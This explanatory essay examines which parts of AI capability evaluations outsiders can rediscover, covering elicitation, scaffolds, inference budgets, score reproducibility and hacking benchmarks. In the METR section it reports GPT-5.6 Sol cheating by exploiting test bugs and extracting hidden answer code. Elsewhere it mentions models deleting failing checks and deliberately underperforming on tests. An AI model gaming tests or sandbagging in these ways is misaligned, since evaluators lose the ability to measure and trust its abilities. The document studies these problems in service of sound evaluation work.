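# Which parts of an AI capability evaluation are hard to rediscover

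## The parts of a capability evaluation, and what rediscovery means

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program and, with the right software, operate a computer. The companies that build the models, government institutes and independent research groups all run evaluations. Some evaluators want to compare products. Others want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, because decisions about releasing or restricting the model depend on the answer.

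Most evaluations end in a headline capability level: a score, a length of task, or a judgement that a model has crossed some threshold. Reaching that result takes know-how, which includes ways of drawing performance out of the model, the software around it, sometimes further training, and test tasks that experts have built. Outsiders who can use the same model can often find the capability level themselves. Rediscovering the know-how takes them more effort, and how much more depends on the part.

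### One test from start to finish

Take an invented case. An institute wants to know how large a software repair a newly released model can carry out without help.

An evaluation starts with access to the model. The institute sends the model text over the internet and gets text back, but never handles its weights (the numbers set by training). Even the way it gets access can change the result. Nine countries and the European Union pool their testing methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one of them accepts shorter inputs.

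The next part is the prompt, the instructions that the model gets with each task. First versions tend to fail for trivial reasons. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures how well models work on their own, lists typical examples in its guidelines for evaluators: the model says it can't use the internet when it can, describes a fix but leaves someone else to make it, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Clearer instructions or a small software change can correct many of these failures.

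A language model by itself only produces text. To open files and run programs, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory, steps and checks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes evaluation software called Inspect, and its *Tutorial* contains a minimal scaffold. In this scaffold, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats, all inside an isolated computer. The tutorial's sample test allows three submissions and thirty messages.

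Those limits are part of the inference budget, which is the tokens (short chunks of text), attempts, time or money that a model may use on a task. In a protocol that accompanied its guidelines, METR (2024) proposed a budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour that the task would take. A repair that takes $150 of an engineer's time would therefore get at least $300 of computing. If the institute spent much less, a low score might reflect the small budget rather than the model's ability.

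The institute could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples such as good repair sessions. This requires the model's weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer, and the institute skips it.

For its tasks, the institute writes sixty faulty programs from scratch, so that no solution exists on the public web. It pays engineers to repair each one and uses their repair times as the human baseline. It divides the programs into three groups, roughly in the proportions that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests. Three are for a first look, forty-two are for adjusting the prompt and scaffold, and fifteen are left untouched until the end. The network counts adjusting a set-up on the items that produce the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

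Next, hidden checks score each repaired program. The institute repeats every task ten times because success can vary a lot between runs of the same model with the same prompt, as METR found. Staff also read the transcripts, since a model may have passed by deleting the check it was failing, or failed because a bug cut its instructions short. In the second case, METR advises repairing the bug and running the task again, or counting the run as a success, and leaving alone the failures that have no obvious fix.

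Last, the institute turns 150 results into one number. The 2024 protocol has a simple way to do it. Level 0 holds tasks that take a skilled person one to four minutes, and each level after that holds tasks four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages up to a sum S. The headline, in hours, is

H = 4^S / 60

The institute's model scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4. These scores give S = 2.9 and H of about 56 minutes, and the institute announces that the model can do software repairs of that length.

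### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Suppose a second team takes the same model and the same fifteen final tasks, but first spends a month using the forty-two practice programs to improve the prompt and scaffold.

| Level | Time a skilled person needs | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4–16 minutes | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 16–64 minutes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
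| 3 | about 1–4 hours | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | about 4–17 hours | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum S | | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Headline H | | 56 minutes | 128 minutes |

The weights are identical in both columns. The second team did elicitation, which is work done after training to make a model perform as well as it can on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measures and what the model could do with the best known elicitation. The first team's gap is at least 72 minutes. The second team also has a gap if anyone knows a better method, but it can't determine the size of that gap from its own results.

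Small gains look large because H is a power of four. Gaining ten percentage points at each of five levels adds half a point to the sum, which doubles the headline figure. In 2024 METR proposed one hour as a very conservative line, below which it thought a model was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The two teams' results fall on opposite sides of that line.

The table is made up, but the effect is real. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have. UK AISI also describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", with methods that transfer poorly from one model or task to the next. Written guidance is still new. METR called its own guidelines reasoned guesses that it had not tested, and in January 2026 the US National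 Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

People don't quite agree on what elicitation is for. The international network allows for cases where the evaluator wants only typical performance. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses the word only for procedures that put an upper bound on what a model might do. Redwood's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides these procedures into two kinds according to where the danger comes from.

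Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much a person could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. The developer hires a team to stand in for that person. The bound holds if the team is more capable than the people it represents, so checking it mostly means comparing labour and skill. Redwood's example is a team of a hundred full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try. But no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community over several years, so Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation as public methods improve.

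Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns what the model itself might do in deployment if some input triggers dangerous behaviour that did not appear in the test. The hard case is a model that deliberately does badly on the test. Rediscovery applies to human-bounding elicitation, because rediscovery concerns what people with access to a model can work out for themselves.

### Rediscovering a level, a method or a test

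Rediscovery means that an outside group reaches the same result or method without being given it. The invented case has three things to rediscover, and a group can rediscover some without the others.

An outsider rediscovers the level if she tries the model on some repairs of her own and finds that it can do two-hour jobs. She needs access to the model and a few decent tasks, and she may not need the second team's tricks if an ordinary scaffold now works as well.

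Rediscovering the method means working out how to get from 56 minutes to 128. The new prompt must have the same effect as the old one, but the wording can differ, and several prompts may work.

Rediscovering the test means recreating its programs, hidden checks, and engineers' times. The rebuilt test will contain different programs, so a score of 128 minutes on it may not be equivalent to 128 minutes on the original. A hobbyist can have an excellent method without being able to measure how good it is.

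Under METR's rule, an evaluator has done enough elicitation when another team could not rapidly and predictably raise the score. Applying the rule means guessing what other teams' methods could achieve. A more patient group may still find a slow or unpredictable way to raise the score.

Evaluators have several reasons for keeping any of the three parts to themselves. One is misuse. A criminal can use a recipe that draws a dangerous ability out of a model as well as a tester can, and can learn from even a bare headline which model to try. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ widely in their skill at elicitation, which suggests that withholding a recipe hinders the less skilled most. Another reason is contamination, where test material reaches a model's training data and the score no longer measures ability. METR kept part of its task suite private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches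 AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a programme in 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen. Know-how is also worth money, since a scaffold that gets more work out of a model is useful well beyond testing. And an evaluator who sees a model before its release may have signed a contract that forbids publication.

### Tacit knowledge

Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because people who are willing to share a skill often fail to convey it in writing. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to describe this. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins (2001) defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that nobody has put, or can put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions.

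Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. It was a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half that pressure. The laboratory had first made it work in 1968, and the laser had stayed classified for two years. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days.

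*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that, in the summer of 1971, had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at each, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. Every laboratory that learned the technique did so through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff, and only from people who had built a working laser. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one failed.

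Some of this was concealment. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for others to do it too. Nobody refused visitors outright, but some scientists answered only the questions they were asked.

The other difficulties are harder to attribute to anyone's intentions. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work. In another case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. The source laboratory for one design supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to a template, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both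 of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that not comparing notes wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

Collins thought the case was probably better suited to his argument than most, because the field was new and the work was practical, and this limits what the case can prove. He also recorded that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, which points the other way. With enough skill and equipment, rediscovering a method may sometimes be quicker than learning it from an article.

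Elicitation is also new and practical, but much of it ends up as software, and a copied program runs, whereas a copied laser may not work. Collins (2001) describes how packaging a difficult procedure lets others use it without the tacit knowledge it once required. Inspect does this for the basic scaffold, which now takes a few lines of code. The package doesn't include the judgement behind it, such as which failures the team decided to pursue, what it tried and dropped, and what it would change for the next model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to record some of this, including which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final set-up. It is uncertain how much of the judgement can be written down. When an unusually detailed article on the laser appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers,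 an American laboratory that wanted to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

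## Headline capability levels that anyone with model access can reproduce

Measuring a model's capability level is easier than the laser builders' task of making a device work, because the measurement can be approximate. For example, someone checking whether a model can do two-hour software repairs can get a score that is several points off and still reach the same answer.

She also has a choice of tests. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. Its page on one test, *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, links to about forty others, from competition mathematics to legal work. A model that has improved a lot will usually score higher on several of them.

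Tests with little in common can show the same result. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact, 4.2% of the time, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates came from an internal test that outsiders can't run. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI changed the rates to 2% and 9.4% within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% and 92% on its own test. The percentages differ widely, but every pair shows Astra hallucinating much less than Sol.

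### How far independent scores differ

An outsider needs the model's public interface and a public test to check an exact score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out through the command line, in fields such as software, science and security. In September, Artificial Analysis ran all of them three times on each model. Its results appear here beside OpenAI's, along with two models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

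| Model | OpenAI's figure | Artificial Analysis's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | +1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | −3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | +2.6 |

One task is worth about 1.5 points, so the widest gap is two or three tasks. Both organisations ranked the four models in the same order, but Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's figures and by 7.1 in the independent ones. Artificial Analysis also ran Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding software, and got 56% instead of 59%, a change about as large as the difference between the two organisations' scores.

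The two also agree on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows across business software. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 41.4% of tasks, and Artificial Analysis got 41.6%. Artificial Analysis's headline figure for the same run is 68.5%, but that includes partial credit for unfinished workflows, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 41.4%. Artificial Analysis ran the test on tasks that aren't public, so an ordinary user could run only the public ones.

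Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, compared its scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, with scores that eight developers had published or endorsed for models from 2023 to 2025. The scores differed by 0.2 to 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) covers more benchmarks than Epoch and finds a wider gap. It matched 194 cases in which a developer and an outside organisation had run the same model on the same test, and the developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). This is weaker evidence than Epoch's because, according to SPAR Research's *How We Built This*, language models did the matching, only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and an audit found 27 methodological problems. SPAR also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which doesn't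 fit its 5.0-point average. A gap of one to five points still seems a fair expectation when both sides use similar set-ups.

Reproduced scores can differ from the original by ten points or more. In 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI got 55% over sixteen runs. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't say which, since evaluators often don't report their prompt or temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). The Decoder describes a later Epoch experiment in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same multiple-choice questions, depending on the configuration.

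Published scores for the same model can differ even when the weights are identical. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected published scores for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Three companies reported 89.5%, 90.4% and 92.9% for one such model on a mathematics competition. The competition has 30 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one problem. For another model, NVIDIA reported 58.3% on the Multi-challenge benchmark, while the benchmark's owner reported 45.3%.

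Developers could help readers by running every model they compare under one set-up, but most don't. *The novelty exposed* (2026) looked at 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined discussions on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and found that about half of the 12 discussions about benchmarks involved trouble reproducing a reported score. That sample is tiny, and people who reproduce a score without difficulty presumably have little reason to start a discussion.

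### Rankings hold up better than scores

An outsider who can't match a score exactly may still be able to tell which of two systems is better. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested this with published results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The study compared agents, meaning models together with their scaffolds.

The procedure hides some of the agents, such as all those built on one scaffold. It uses only the remaining agents to pick a subset of the benchmark's tasks and fit a formula that turns results on the subset into a score on the full benchmark. It then predicts the hidden agents' full scores and compares the predicted scores and ranking with the real ones.

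Ndzomga measured the accuracy of the predicted scores with R², which is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the predictions are no better than giving every agent the average score. R² was 0.90 when the procedure hid one agent at a time, 0.65 when it hid a whole scaffold, and 0.54 when it hid a random fifth of the agents. Ndzomga measured the accuracy of the predicted order with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. It stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 throughout.

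Kendall's τ, a stricter measure, is easier to interpret. It counts the pairs of agents that the prediction puts in the right order (C) and the wrong order (D). Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and the share of pairs in the right order is (τ + 1) / 2. The lowest value of τ was 0.80, for hidden scaffolds, which means that 90% of pairs came out right. That figure uses the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Averaged over all the ways Ndzomga tried, τ was 0.73, or between 86% and 87% of pairs.

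Rankings can be right even when scores are wrong, because many distortions affect every agent. A clumsy scaffold that lowers every agent's score by a fifth leaves their order unchanged. Ndzomga argues that this makes rankings more defensible than scores, especially since many widely used agent benchmarks contain flawed tasks.

Ranking agents is also cheap. A task that all agents or no agents solve doesn't help rank them. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them succeed. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the ranking. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the median run cost $163 in model provider fees, and running only the remaining tasks saved about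 $95.

Someone who wants only the level therefore needs much less of the evaluator's know-how. She can run a new model with an ordinary scaffold on a few dozen well-chosen tasks and compare it with models whose abilities are already public. If it scores clearly above a model that can do two-hour repairs, it can probably do them too, provided the benchmark tests the same kind of work. She needs earlier results for this comparison. Ndzomga puts the minimum at five to ten agents run on the full benchmark and recommends about fifteen for stable comparisons, but some leaderboards publish their results task by task, so she may not have to pay for those runs. Her list of tasks will also go out of date when models improve sharply and start to solve all of them.

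Ndzomga showed that part of a benchmark can predict how agents rank on the whole benchmark, but not that one model will beat another regardless of which scaffold they share. Seven of the eight benchmarks included only two scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds each on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score from 66.7% to 40.0%. The paper concluded that the apparent ranking depended on the scaffold, although with so few tasks none of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found that a single model's score could vary by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

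Models with similar scores can swap ranks when different evaluators test them. On DeepSWE, another coding test, OpenAI reported 74.1% for Astra and 72.7% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis got 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol. An outsider can trust a ranking when the gap is large, as on Terminal-Bench, where Astra led Sol by about 20 points in three separate measurements.

### When the scoring rule decides the level

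A ranking alone can't establish absolute headline levels, such as the length of task a model can complete or a judgement that it has crossed a threshold. Ndzomga advises against using shortened tests when an evaluator needs an absolute claim. For such claims, the evaluator's scoring rules can matter more than anything else in the set-up.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an extreme case. METR now reports its headline result as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

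METR normally counts attempts where the model cheated as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

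The estimates vary widely because they depend on a small number of long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative tasks. The highest estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

The 11.3-hour figure is hard to reproduce without knowing the rule used for handling cheating. An outsider would have to apply the same rule and detect the cheating, which takes careful reading of transcripts. They could also get a different rate of cheating, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects it.

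METR still reached a rough judgement that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outsider can draw the same trend and run many public benchmarks, so the rough judgement was probably easier to reproduce than the number.

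### Results that need more than public access

The version that an evaluator tests may differ from the one on sale. METR had access to a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one, and could read the raw reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what outside evaluators may receive into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Access to the model ranges from black-box (sending text and reading the output) through grey-box (limited access to the model's internals) to white-box (full access). An evaluator's black-box access can include much more than a customer gets.

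| What the evaluator gets | Depth of access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A version without training to refuse harmful requests, or with the safety filters off | Black-box | Measuring abilities that the public version withholds |
| Raw reasoning | Black-box | Telling a refusal or a half-hearted attempt from a real inability |
| The probability of each token the model might produce | Grey-box | More precise estimates from fewer runs |
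| Unfiltered fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Grey-box | A firmer upper bound on what the model can do |
| The model's internal states and training signals | White-box | Finding abilities that never appear in its answers |

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, which they match to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The lowest level includes the first two rows of the table, some information about training and safeguards, and at least 20 working days. They would use it for minor updates and low-risk models. The next level adds the two grey-box rows, and the highest adds white-box access. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

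An ordinary user has less than the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on the commercial version can hide what a model is capable of, and that rate limits may prevent a tester from gathering enough runs. However, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model and inspect its internals.

The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week before its release. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with so little time mostly rely on basic prompting and public benchmarks. Customers can use the same methods once the model is on sale, and they can take as long as they like.

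Developers may also test a model with more computing than they give customers. In December 2024 OpenAI's research chief said that its unreleased o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with aggressive computing settings. Business Ghana reported that Epoch got about 10% from the public version, which used less computing. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

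Outside users are least able to reproduce results on dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and reported 100%, compared with 78.5% for Sol. The released version will review code for security problems and fix them, but it refuses to write attacks. A customer who ran ExploitBench through the public interface would therefore mostly get refusals. OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions for some users through a programme called Daybreak, which may let them check more of its cyber results.

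## Prompting methods and inference budgets

The know-how that is easiest to rediscover requires only the access a paying customer has. An evaluator rewrites the prompt or pays for more tokens and more attempts, without changing the model's weights. An outsider with the same interface can try everything she tries.

### What the methods change and what they cost

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer the task calls for. The model has to read the examples with every question, so each answer takes more computing. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the increase at five to fifty times.

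Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This helps most with problems that take several operations in a row, since the model can build on intermediate results it has written. The reasoning may be ten times as long as the answer, which makes the reply up to ten times as expensive.

Task decomposition prompts the model to split a problem into parts and solve them one at a time. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a prompt with a planning step and no worked examples did about as well as chain-of-thought prompting with examples, and sometimes better. A more elaborate version, Tree of Thoughts, has the model propose several candidates for each step, rate them and continue from the best. It did much better than simpler prompts on puzzles such as small crosswords, but probably used over 100 times as much compute.

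The evaluator can also have the model answer many times and pick one answer. If the task itself confirms a correct answer, as a login does with a password, one success in ten tries is enough. Otherwise, she can submit the most common answer (majority voting) or use a verifier, a model trained to rate answers. In one experiment, a verifier chose among 100 solutions to each mathematics word problem. A model with 6 billion weights and a verifier beat one with 175 billion weights and no verifier, but took about 200 times the usual computation to run.

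Choosing among several attempts doesn't always help. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a hierarchy. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra took three times as many tokens as a single run, but consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points and majority vote raised it by only 0.5. Using the answer key to pick the best run added 4.5 points, the most that any method of choosing among those three runs could have gained.

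### Converting a method into training compute

These methods raise scores on different tests, and five points on one test may mean more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

The calculation starts with a model trained with an amount of compute C. The evaluator measures its score without the method, then measures the higher score p* that it gets with the method. Next she estimates C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the method. The compute-equivalent gain is

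CEG = C′ / C

On two sets of arithmetic problems, chain-of-thought prompting helped the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters would have. All versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute to train. The gain from prompting was therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

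| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on two arithmetic tests, less on others | Up to 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics word problems | 200 |
| A million attempts at a coding problem instead of a thousand | Over 100 | About 1,000 |

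The gain can also be expressed as time. Suppose that the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold each year. A method with a gain of 10 is then worth

t = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years

of growth. A developer who has the method gets a score today that the largest model would otherwise reach in about 17 months.

This figure leaves out improvements in developers' algorithms and data, which would close the gap sooner. The formula also ignores the cost of running the method, which is small for one demonstration but large for a product with millions of users. Davidson and colleagues didn't estimate the labour that went into developing the methods. They suspect that gains shrink when people combine several methods on the same task, so two gains of 10 probably don't multiply to 100.

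The gain also depends on the test. For a mathematics model that combined extra training with majority voting, the estimated gain on one benchmark was 1.2 million, which the formula converts to almost nine years. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausible and point out that a large gain may only mean that extra training compute does little to improve scores on that test. They ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have picked benchmarks that favored their methods.

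Growth in compute alone would take 1.4 years to catch up with a secret method. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because someone else might find the method sooner, and might think of a one-line prompt in an afternoon.

### How METR searches for improvements

Finding the right prompt for a new model takes trial and error, and METR's guidelines set out a procedure for it. The evaluator gives the model the best available tools and instructions, runs it on a development set (practice tasks kept apart from the test set) and reads the transcripts to find out why it failed.

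She then sorts the failures. A spurious failure has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, the model might wait for a confirmation that nobody will send, or assume that a hard task must contain a mistake. METR's test is whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the problem, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious problem, but if it guesses too high as often as too low, the failure is probably real.

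Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or lose track of something it read earlier. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task would hurt performance on others. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less to fix this would cause mistakes on other tasks.

The evaluator fixes the spurious failures, tries to reduce the others, and reruns the development set. She can stop once she has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing in their place.

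The evaluator runs the test set only after that. METR sets a token budget for each task, scores each run and combines the scores. Spurious failures still don't count against the model. If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, she may have fitted her prompt to the development tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest that the elicitation was poor. A reviewer can check her work by reading the transcripts of the failed runs and the reason she recorded for each.

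Even a careful search misses some methods, and other people will keep inventing new ones after it ends. METR therefore recommends a safety margin and has outlined research that could help decide its size. Davidson and colleagues suggest making the threshold easier to cross as one way to build in a margin. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

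METR says in its *autonomy evals guide* that it hopes a small, experienced team could do this level of elicitation within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. An outsider who starts from scratch has to repeat that work, even if the finished prompt is only a page long.

### How well methods transfer

UK AISI's protocol is a checklist for experiments that compare elicitation methods. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, and keep test material from leaking into the tuning. The checklist also covers prompt design, tool use and fixing glaring failures. Staff report both the methods that worked and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones.

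METR's routine is meant to produce a sound score for one model. UK AISI also wants lessons it can apply to the next experiment, although it admits that methods transfer poorly.

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) added the same reasoning prompt to a spatial reasoning test for many models. At one level of the test, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the top level, most open-weight models lost between 14 and 27 points, largely because they stopped giving their answers in the required format.

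A prompting method that helped older models can also stop helping newer ones, or even lower their scores. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that models already trained to reason gained little from chain-of-thought prompts and took 20% to 80% longer. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), worked examples with reasoning taken from the test's own data lowered the scores of such models. An evaluator who reuses the prompt that worked best on older models may therefore underestimate a newer one.

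### InterCode-CTF

The history of InterCode-CTF, a hacking benchmark, shows how much ordinary methods can change a result. The benchmark has 100 capture-the-flag exercises from a practice site for high-school students. In each one, the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to *InterCode* (2023), neither people nor AI agents can solve most of the exercises in a single try, so the benchmark lets an agent run a command, see the result and try again.

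| Date | Who ran the test | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The benchmark's developers | 40 of 100 |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 |
| September 2024 | The EnIGMA project | 72 of 100 |
| December 2024 | Palisade Research | 81 of 85 |

Google DeepMind's result had suggested that models were weak at hacking, and EnIGMA credited its higher score to specially built interactive tools. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, then reached 95% without those tools. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group did this over several weeks with published techniques. The agent wrote down a thought before each action and made a plan partway through. It had thirty turns instead of ten, and five attempts at each exercise.

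No single change explains the result. When Turtayev and colleagues undid their changes one at a time, the agent solved three fewer exercises without the plan, four fewer with only ten turns, and ten fewer with a smaller model. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, which did no better than their simpler design.

A separate test of repeated attempts used the benchmark's original ten-step design. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 exercises with one attempt and 53 with ten, while GPT-4o solved 26 with one and 43 with ten. If GPT-4o had had the same 30% chance on every exercise, ten independent attempts would have solved 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of them. It solved about half, because repetition helped only on exercises that the model could sometimes do with that set-up, and there were many it couldn't do.

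The scores in the table aren't strictly comparable. The groups used different models, and Palisade left out 15 exercises, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. Counting those as failures would reduce its score to 81%, which is still above EnIGMA's. Contamination is a more serious concern. The agent sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other exercises, and when told to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those were probably easy to guess. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but they still thought most of the improvement was genuine.

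Turtayev and colleagues considered the benchmark saturated and recommended harder sets, including NYU-CTF and 3CB. Evaluators have since built longer exercises, such as UK AISI's narrow cyber suite, whose longest task takes a skilled person 12 hours. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

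Evaluators also use cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes software that assembles ranges automatically from single exercises. The software produced 1,148 ranges, and the models tested often completed the early steps but failed to keep going.

### Token budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to give models large token budgets, since most models got stuck early and wasted the extra tokens. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

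Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

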